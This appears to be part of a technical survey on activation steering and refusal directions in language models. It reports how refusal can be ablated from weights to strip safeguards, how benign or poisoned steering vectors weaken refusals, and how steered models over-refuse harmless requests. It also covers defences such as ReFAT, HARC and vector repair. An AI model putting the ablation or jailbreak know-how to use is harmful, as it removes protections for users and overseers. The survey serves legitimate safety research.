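v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

Steering adds this vector to an activation x with a chosen strength α:

x ← x + α · v

A second operation, called projecting out, removes whatever an activation has along the direction. With r for v rescaled to a length of 1, it is

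x ← x − (r · x) r

The term r · x measures how far the activation extends along the direction.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of the usual thousands, and the mean is (5, 7) with the behaviour and (2, 3) without it. Then v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). For an activation x of (4, 2), r · x is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.

| Operation | Result | Amount along the direction |
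|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Add v | (7, 6) | 9 |
| Subtract v | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Project out | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Subtracting v exactly undoes adding it, but projecting out the direction is irreversible because different activations can give the same result. For example, (4, 2) and (7, 6) both become (1.6, −1.2). Projection may also push the model into a state that it rarely reaches on ordinary input, because it sets the component along the direction to zero, while the average example without the behaviour has a component of 3.6.

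The subtraction also picks up every other difference between the two sets of examples. If the polite examples are longer than the rude ones, a politeness vector will probably lengthen replies too. Even a vector made for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) break such vectors into separate concepts. They found that a vector made from unsafe replies minus safe ones included components related to rejecting requests, and that removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They also cite a case in which steering toward awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

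### Steering as an alignment tool

Truthfulness was an early target of steering. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method, shifts selected activations toward a "truthful" direction. The later Adaptive Activation Steering uses several truthfulness vectors for different kinds of false statement and steers more strongly when the activations look less truthful. Other researchers have made vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a vector should make the model more sycophantic when added to its activations and less when subtracted.

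Developers can also learn a vector instead of computing one by averaging. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, did this to protect models that take both images and text. They combined vectors for several kinds of harm, then adjusted the combined vector using reinforcement learning that rewarded low toxicity and answers that matched the image. The toxicity reward came from Detoxify, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had used for the opposite purpose.

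The simplest way to strengthen refusal is to add a vector for it, but this also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by adding the vector only when the model's activations suggest that the request is harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested one such method, CAST, against four jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the average attack success rate from 43% to 36%, but refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 11% to 28%. On Qwen2.5 7B the attack success rate fell from 63% to 59%, and those refusals rose from 9% to 13%. Chua, Wu and colleagues used CAST as a baseline for their own method, so it might do better if its inventors tuned it.

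The check in conditional steering uses a direction as a detector. In the worked example, r · x averages 8.6 with the behaviour and 3.6 without it. A detector with its threshold halfway between these averages, at 6.1, would classify the activation (4, 2) as lacking the behaviour. The check adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built a detector called Latent Guard from a model's internal representation of harm. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion against a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

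Results on test sets like this don't show how well a detector would work on a service's real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests raises about ten false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to refusal. They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they looked for one vector, now known as the refusal direction, that would induce refusal when added and suppress it when projected out.

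Every model tested had a refusal direction. Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting the direction out of their activations sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe content. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

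Defenders and attackers can use the same measurement because it records a difference, which can be added or subtracted. Both would start from the same two sets of requests and compute the same numbers. The attacker doesn't need examples of harmful answers, which fine-tuning a model to comply usually requires.

The change can also be made permanent by editing the model's weights. Each layer adds the result of a matrix multiplication to the activations, and projecting out a direction is also linear. Applying the projection once to the matrices therefore has the same effect as applying it to every activation while the model runs. The edited model can no longer add anything along the refusal direction, and it runs without steering software. The technique is called refusal ablation, and practitioners call the weight edit abliteration.

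Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | GCG | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |

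GCG searched for a new string for every request, while ablation changed each model once. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the edited models still refused most requests, but an attacker who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones don't uniformly resist the edit better, according to Young.

The refusal direction also helps explain why strings like GCG's work. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests normally produced a high reading along the direction, and adding random text barely changed that reading. Adding an optimised string lowered it to about the level that harmless requests produced. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model, so other strings may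 work differently.

### The dispute over geometry

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and cautioned that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. They presented their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to find it. Later researchers have disagreed about how many directions there are and what they represent.

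Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that a cone of directions controls refusal. In two dimensions, for example, all the directions between north and east form a cone. Every direction in a refusal cone should induce refusal when added to the model's activations and suppress it when projected out. They learned the directions by gradient descent, with a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

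Two perpendicular directions might still be parts of a single mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of them, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others in any layer, and found several whose removal still suppressed refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the usual averaged direction.

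*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions are needed to both induce and suppress a behaviour reliably. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and adding more brought little improvement. But several different directions could each control refusal on their own.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a cone contains many directions that control refusal, but an attacker may need only one of them. Young makes the same point, and adds that removing each extra direction takes away some of the model's capacity. A cone is harder to defend than a single direction, because protecting one direction leaves others open to attack. Training a model to withstand ablation would therefore have to cover more than the direction that averaging finds.

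*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that steering Llama and Qwen models toward a compliant persona suppressed refusal, even though the persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The steering therefore can't have worked by simply cancelling the refusal direction, which is a related reason not to monitor only one direction.

A single direction also doesn't account for every kind of refusal. When Wang and colleagues told models to refuse all requests, including harmless ones, removing five directions didn't reliably stop the refusals. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became incoherent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing questions about the model itself. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding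 kind of refusal.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) take a third view, that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. To test this, they took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether each one could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

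The second half of this test is weaker than the first. The researchers posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, where a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may just promote words the model has learned to use in refusals. If so, steering could produce "No" whatever the model's activations indicated about harm, so the answer would reveal little about them.

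Chua and colleagues provide further evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. They measured both directions at the end of successful jailbreak prompts. A persona-based attack lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. PAIR, which rewrites requests, did the reverse. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction alone decides whether a model complies. Under these two attacks, both readings rose again once the models began to write harmful replies, but too late to prevent the replies.

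If this view is right, ablation can stop a model from refusing while leaving information about harm in its activations. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harm. A company that lets customers fine-tune the models it hosts could therefore keep using that representation to detect harmful instructions.

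Chua and colleagues' defence, HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests and replies activate both directions together, which means an attacker has to suppress both. The average success rate of the four jailbreaks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless prompts, and their average score on general tests hardly changed.

HARC did much less against an attack that disguised requests as code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. That attack had left both readings low, so the training had little signal to strengthen. A short round of fine-tuning on harmful examples also undid the defence. Chua and colleagues suggest that the defence is easier to reverse because it changes so little of the model, which also helps preserve the model's abilities.

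### What ablation damages

Early tests suggested that ablation did little damage. Arditi and colleagues found that most models scored close to the originals on general knowledge, science and arithmetic. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, and a truthful answer to these can resemble a refusal, so removing refusal may directly cause part of the loss.

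Part of the drop in TruthfulQA score also comes from an imprecise direction. On Gemma 2 9B, projecting out the averaged direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out Wollschläger and colleagues' learned direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the learned directions reduced this loss by about 40% on average.

Two studies of specialised uses found larger losses. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) considered ablation for legal work, in which a model must translate and summarise descriptions of crimes. The edit cut the share of sanitised summaries from 12.3% to 3.7% and hardly affected translation quality, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that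 TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8% with heavier ablation, while arithmetic showed no significant loss. At one level of ablation, the score on one military test hardly changed and the score on another fell by 16.2%. Results on a few standard benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how well an edited model will do a particular job.

Benchmarks measure ability and can miss changes in how a model makes judgments. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested for such changes with a task unrelated to refusal. Original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over the next week. Each version made five predictions per stock each week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

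The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both versions saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so the market's rise over most of the period doesn't explain the difference. The edited models were no better at predicting. When asked to criticise their own decisions, they wrote more but used fewer words of doubt. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

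The optimism result is the strongest of these because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. He also took unusual care over the comparison. The two versions in his pilot had been compressed differently, and the pilot's main finding did not hold up in a cleaner test. When he later discovered that an outdated template was garbling the instructions given to the edited Gemma, he reran that whole part of the experiment.

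The study still can't show that removing refusal caused the optimism. One group produced both edited models, and its exact procedure isn't public. Fafuła had no comparison model with an unrelated direction removed, so any edit of this size might have had a similar effect. The study also tested the models in only one role, in one language, and on one kind of decision. It does show that these two widely available edited models differ from the originals in more than their refusals.

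### Adding and removing refusal are not opposites

The symmetry claim is not exactly true of the arithmetic, because people usually suppress refusal by projecting the vector out, which is not the inverse of adding it. Subtracting the vector would be the inverse, but people prefer projection partly because it does less damage. Arditi and colleagues found that projection disturbed a model's predictions on ordinary text less than methods based on addition did.

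*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) tested both operations on 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond a model's abilities. The directions for these were clearly different, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. The direction mostly affected how the models refused, for example by objecting on moral grounds or by stating that they have no body.

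Removing a direction depended much more on which one it was. The table shows how many refusals of a mixed set of prompts disappeared:

| Model | Removing a direction from one kind of refusal | Removing a direction from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

In another of their tests, removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but 30% to 50% of refusals of several other kinds remained. The low figures in the table therefore don't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who tested only harmful requests. A direction from one kind of refusal is usually enough to make a model refuse, but stopping it from refusing requires a direction that matches the kind of refusal being suppressed.

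By this measure, removing refusal is harder than adding it, but the result is more useful. Adding a refusal direction to Gemma at full strength made it refuse at least 93% of harmless requests, and weaker settings that improved refusal of harmful requests still increased false refusals. Conditional steering exists because defenders need to stop harmful answers without spoiling ordinary ones. Attackers don't face this tradeoff, because a model that has stopped refusing still answers harmless requests.

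## Harmless steering that weakens safety

Steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as shorter answers or a fixed format, can unintentionally weaken its refusals, because the steering vector shifts the same activations that refusal depends on. Since 2025, several studies have found that models steered for harmless purposes fulfil more harmful requests. The problem matters most for hosted models, because once a provider has added a vector that weakens refusal, anyone can exploit it with ordinary prompts.

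### Steering for helpfulness and format

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of vector that a developer might deploy. They made a compliance vector by pairing 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, and a JSON vector by comparing a model's activations on prompts with and without a request for JSON. They added these vectors to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which date from 2023 and 2024.

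Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% on Gemma and by 2 or 3 percentage points on the Llama models. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the requests' success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. For Llama 3, the harm far outweighed the benefit. The unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless prompts, so the vector reduced needless refusals by two percentage points but increased harmful compliance by 36.5.

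Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. The table shows success rates on Llama 2 for three automated attacks in which a language model rewrites the request:

| Attack | Requests tested | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |

With 50 requests, the four-point rise for PAIR under the JSON vector is only two requests, but every figure moved in the same direction.

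Xiong and colleagues computed a direction that separates refusing from complying, then reversed its sign. Although their instructions were all harmless, the vector was close in design to a reversed refusal direction, so the compliance result is less surprising than it seems. The JSON vector is better evidence of an unintended side effect, because nothing in its examples concerned refusal.

### Random directions and benign features

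In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added each of 1,000 random vectors to a model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama 3 8B fulfilled 17% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B fulfilled 10%. Across models and types of request, random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so they didn't inflate these figures.

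They also tested vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a common source of directions for steering. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is its strength. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. This restriction encourages each feature to respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Python programming. A developer can use the feature as a steering vector.

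Korznikov and colleagues used 1,000 features that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had published for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with them produced an average compliance rate of 11%, and 668 of them made the model fulfil at least five of the 100 harmful requests. The most effective feature, which Goodfire's tools labelled "brand identity", made it fulfil 49. A feature's success on one request poorly predicted its success on others, so a developer can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a handful of prompts.

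The study found features two to four points more harmful than random vectors under identical conditions, but it compared them on a single harmful request, so the evidence that meaningful features are worse than noise is weak. The evidence that both can weaken refusal is much better, though the steering vectors were large. They were between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation, and the 17% and 11% averages came from the top of that range. Still, the "brand identity" feature also produced harmful answers through Goodfire's hosted service at its default settings, so the problem isn't limited to extreme steering strengths.

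Most of these models are old. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found widespread harmful compliance in the newer Qwen3.5-27B, but their steering wasn't harmless, because the vectors came from fine-tuning on insecure code and other harmful material.

### Why refusal weakens

The best-supported explanation is that a steering vector can partly oppose the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way:

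cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ · ‖r‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a tone vector has a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction, adding the tone vector also subtracts some of the refusal direction.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then measured how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful requests, both alone and with two simple jailbreak templates. Without a template, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points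 and a fall of 50.

A trait's name did not reliably predict the effect of steering toward it. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect. But steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak, and so did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering toward that opposition also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

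Cosine similarity predicted these effects far better. Under the jailbreak template where the pattern was clearest, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors on five of the six models, but only 2% on the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. On Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine 0.1 further from refusal was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 points on Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. They may be right, but one unit of strength doesn't change every model's activations by the same proportion, because the lengths of the vectors and activations differ.

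Overlap doesn't easily explain why random vectors weaken safety. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction in that space is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. General disruption is a more natural explanation. Adding a perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation makes the result √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, times as long as the original. Each layer rescales activations before processing them, so the original activation shrinks to about 45% of its usual size. At the lowest steering strength in *The Rogue Scalpel*, it shrinks to 80%.

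*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports this account of large doses. Three random vectors had no effect on the models' behaviour when they were shorter than the activations, but one of the three partly broke down refusals when it was longer. Results from very strong random steering may therefore be weak evidence of what a moderate dose of a well-made vector does.

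However, disruption can't fully explain the effect of even random vectors. When Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had succeeded on the same request, the average vector worked about four times as often on other requests as a random vector did, although it did worse on one model. Averaging mostly cancels whatever the vectors don't share, so the successful ones probably had some direction in common.

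Xiong and colleagues instead emphasise the first tokens of the reply. They found that the KL divergence between the original and steered models' predictions on 125 harmful replies was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly settled. Because refusal depends mostly on these early tokens, a small shift there can be enough to start a compliant answer. They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the region occupied by harmless prompts at a late layer. That figure is only a rough indication because it comes from a two-dimensional projection, which distorts distances.

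The first-token account is compatible with the other two because it describes where in the reply the damage appears, and either overlap or disruption could cause that damage.

The experiment that best separates overlap from disruption is one in which Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector before adding it. If overlap caused all the harm, the projection should have eliminated it. If disruption caused all the harm, the projection should have made almost no difference, because the vector would still be nearly as long. (A vector with a cosine of −0.2 keeps 98% of its length.)

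Averaged over attacks, projection reduced the change in success rates by 11% on Qwen2.5 3B and by 15% to 25% on the other five models. On Qwen2.5 14B under one template, for instance, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Overlap with this direction therefore causes only about a fifth of the effect.

This is consistent with the 85% figure. The regression shows which vectors do more harm, and the projection shows how much of that harm passes through one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, so a vector that opposes the measured one may well oppose others too. Li and colleagues also suggest this, and add that later layers may rebuild the part that the projection removed.

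### Vectors from someone else

Developers sometimes use vectors that other people made. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts vectors for popular open-weight models, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, can load them. This creates a supply-chain risk, because a well-meaning developer may deploy a vector from someone who intends harm.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered example data could turn a formatting or language vector into a jailbreak. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, vectors made from the altered data raised the attack success rate by 19 to 51 points over vectors made from the original data. The altered vectors still controlled formatting or language on harmless prompts about as well as the originals, so a user who tested only that would not have noticed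 the problem.

The study's altered vectors also test the effect of overlap with the refusal direction more cleanly than ordinary vectors do. The original vectors were almost perpendicular to that direction. In seven of the eight combinations of model and purpose, the altered vectors were about as long as the originals, so stronger steering can't explain the increase. Projecting out the refusal direction recovered about 82% of the gap on average and changed performance on the advertised task by at most nine points.

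That repair did much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, probably because the altered data worked mainly through one known direction, while ordinary vectors can weaken refusal through several. In the one case where Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested an attacker who adapted to a limit on overlap, the attacker regained at most 9% of the lost advantage. A site that hosts vectors could therefore use little compute to screen them for overlap, although it would need to compute a refusal direction for each model. The screen would miss vectors that do harm in other ways, so whoever deploys a shared vector still has to test the steered model on harmful requests.

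### Keeping the effect and removing the harm

Li and colleagues describe their results as a fundamental trade-off between control and safety. If they are right, a developer can only choose how much safety to give up for a given amount of steering.

One way to avoid this might be to include harmful prompts in the data used to build a steering vector. Xiong and colleagues did so for their compliance vector, and in a preliminary test the new vector weakened refusal less and was still useful.

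Another approach, preventative steering, applies a vector only during fine-tuning. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they train the model, so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. They remove the vector before using the model. Supporters recommended the method because it preserved scores on general knowledge, but they hadn't tested its effect on refusal.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran that test on three models. With a hallucination vector, attack success fell from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5 14B. Much of this drop probably came from repairing the models' refusal behavior, which fine-tuning on the hallucination data appeared to have damaged.

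Steering with a sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and the results differed between safety tests. On Qwen2.5 14B, one test showed no change, another showed harmful compliance falling from 67% to 61%, and a third showed it rising from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these cases, so they can't serve as a check on safety. Each result comes from a single run, and the smaller changes may be noise.

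Two members of the team that had described the trade-off then produced the strongest evidence against it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argued that projecting out the standard refusal direction works poorly because it isn't necessarily the direction through which a given vector does harm. They let a program learn a better direction, q, for each vector. The repaired vector is

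v′ = v − (q · v) q, rescaled to the length of v

The program adjusts q to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin refusing harmful requests. The repaired vector must also have nearly the same effect as the original on prompts about the intended behaviour, and it must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. The program gives each of these two constraints more weight when the vector violates it, and gives safety more weight when the vector satisfies it.

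Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The table averages attack success over the three vectors and seven conditions, which were plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Repaired | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
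| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

The repaired vectors left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, and Llama nearly as safe. The learned direction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that weren't in its training data. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, false refusals rose by at most about three points over the unsteered models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector for concise answers raised attack success by 8 points, while the repaired version lowered it by 12 and shortened replies slightly more.

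Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector can largely be separated from the useful part. But their formula can also add a push toward refusal that the original vector lacked. Suppose the first number in a vector measures the intended behaviour and the second measures refusal. If v is (10, 0) and q is (0.2, −0.98), then q · v is 2, and subtracting 2q gives (9.6, 1.96), which promotes refusal even though v had no effect on it. A similar effect may explain why steering with a repaired vector made the Qwen models safer than no steering at all. This possibility makes the claim about separability less certain, but a developer who wants a safe vector can use the repair either way.

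Some trade-off remains between lowering attack success and preserving the steering effect. Under the strictest limit on changes to that effect, the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 14B kept 93% of it, and attack success was 2.7 points lower than for the unsteered model. A looser limit lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and kept only 40% of the effect. When Li and Kasneci removed both constraints for the corrigibility vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points.

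The repair also becomes less reliable when steering is stronger. At 1.5 times the normal strength, the original corrigibility vector raised the success rate of one jailbreak on Llama by 47 points, and the repaired vector still raised it by 12.5.

Each vector needs its own repair, which takes about 90 minutes to two hours on one data-centre processor. As a shortcut, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for three vectors and removed that average from a fourth, for sycophancy. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, while a repair made for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. Two hours of computing is a minor burden for a developer who plans to use one vector in a product for months, but it would be a bigger obstacle for a service that lets customers choose among thousands of features and combine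 them freely.

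## Attack methods turned into alignment tools

Repairing a harmless steering vector protects a model from its own developer's changes. Developers have also put attacks into the training process, so that a model learns to stay safe while someone is attacking it. This is called adversarial training, and most versions share a two-part objective:

min over θ, max over a: loss(safe reply | request under attack a)

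The inner part searches for the attack a that makes the safe reply least likely. The outer part then adjusts the model's weights θ to make that reply likely again. An attacker runs only the inner part. The methods differ mainly in what the attack changes and how much compute the search takes.

### Training on prompts found by search

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), an adversarial training method that uses GCG, the greedy search for prompt tokens, to find attack prompts. GCG needed about 20 minutes to find one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, and R2D2 uses eight prompts in each of 500 updates, so starting every search afresh would have taken about 1,300 hours on one processor. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts, improves eight of them a little before each update, and regularly replaces part of the pool. The training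 run took 16 hours on eight processors.

GCG looks for a prompt x that makes a compliant opening t likely. R2D2 adds two losses that push the other way:

away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when that probability is 0.1. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

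GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models of the time. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training alone. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites requests.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, provide a better comparison because they trained the same models with and without the attack. On Mistral 7B, GCG succeeded 57.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 22.7% after R2D2, while PAIR's success rate fell from 43.4% to 39.5%. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's rate fell more than GCG's, by 10 points compared with 6. Training against one attack can therefore help against another, but how much it helps is hard to predict.

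The same search can also produce a defence that leaves the weights alone. Robust prompt optimisation and prompt adversarial tuning, two methods from 2024, look for a string s that the service adds to every request:

min over s, max over a: −log p(refusal | request + a + s)

Prompt adversarial tuning and robust prompt optimisation both build a defensive string by swapping tokens, much as GCG does, but they keep the swaps that make a refusal more likely. Prompt adversarial tuning also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, since a string that made the model refuse everything would otherwise score well. The robust prompt optimisation paper reports that its string cut attack success on GPT-4 to 6%. A company can quickly add such a string to a hosted model.

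### Attacking activations during training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's activations, which avoids the slow search over tokens. At each training step, it uses the gradient to find a small change to the activations that makes a harmful reply likely, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Each step takes about 22 passes through the network, compared with more than 2,500 for R2D2.

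Yu and colleagues compared the activations of harmful requests before and after four kinds of jailbreak and found that all four moved the activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. Removing the direction should therefore simulate many different jailbreaks with little computation and no need to search for each one.

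Their method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing on some of the passes. With q for the share of passes on which it is missing, the loss is

−q · log p(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − q) · log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | harmless request)

The model's activations shift during training, so the program measures the direction again every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds only half a pass per step. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three judges:

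| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal ablation | Network passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 2 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,572 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

Ordinary refusal training achieved almost nothing here, so ReFAT's gains came from the simulated attack, not the extra refusals. Under ablation, the ReFAT model fulfilled 10.4% of harmful requests, close to the 7.6% it fulfilled with no attack. It still answered nearly all harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but its conversation score fell slightly, from 7.24 to 6.98.

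Some GCG prompts still worked. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often switched the conversation to a language or dialect missing from the instructions used to measure the direction.

### Spreading or hiding the refusal direction

ReFAT teaches a model to manage without its refusal direction. Other defences make the direction less important or harder to find.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on long refusals that explain why the request is harmful. After ablation, the refusal rates of ordinary models fell by 70% to 80%, while those of the retrained models fell by at most 10%. A long explanation probably spreads the refusal over many tokens, so no single direction carries all of it. The three models tested were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

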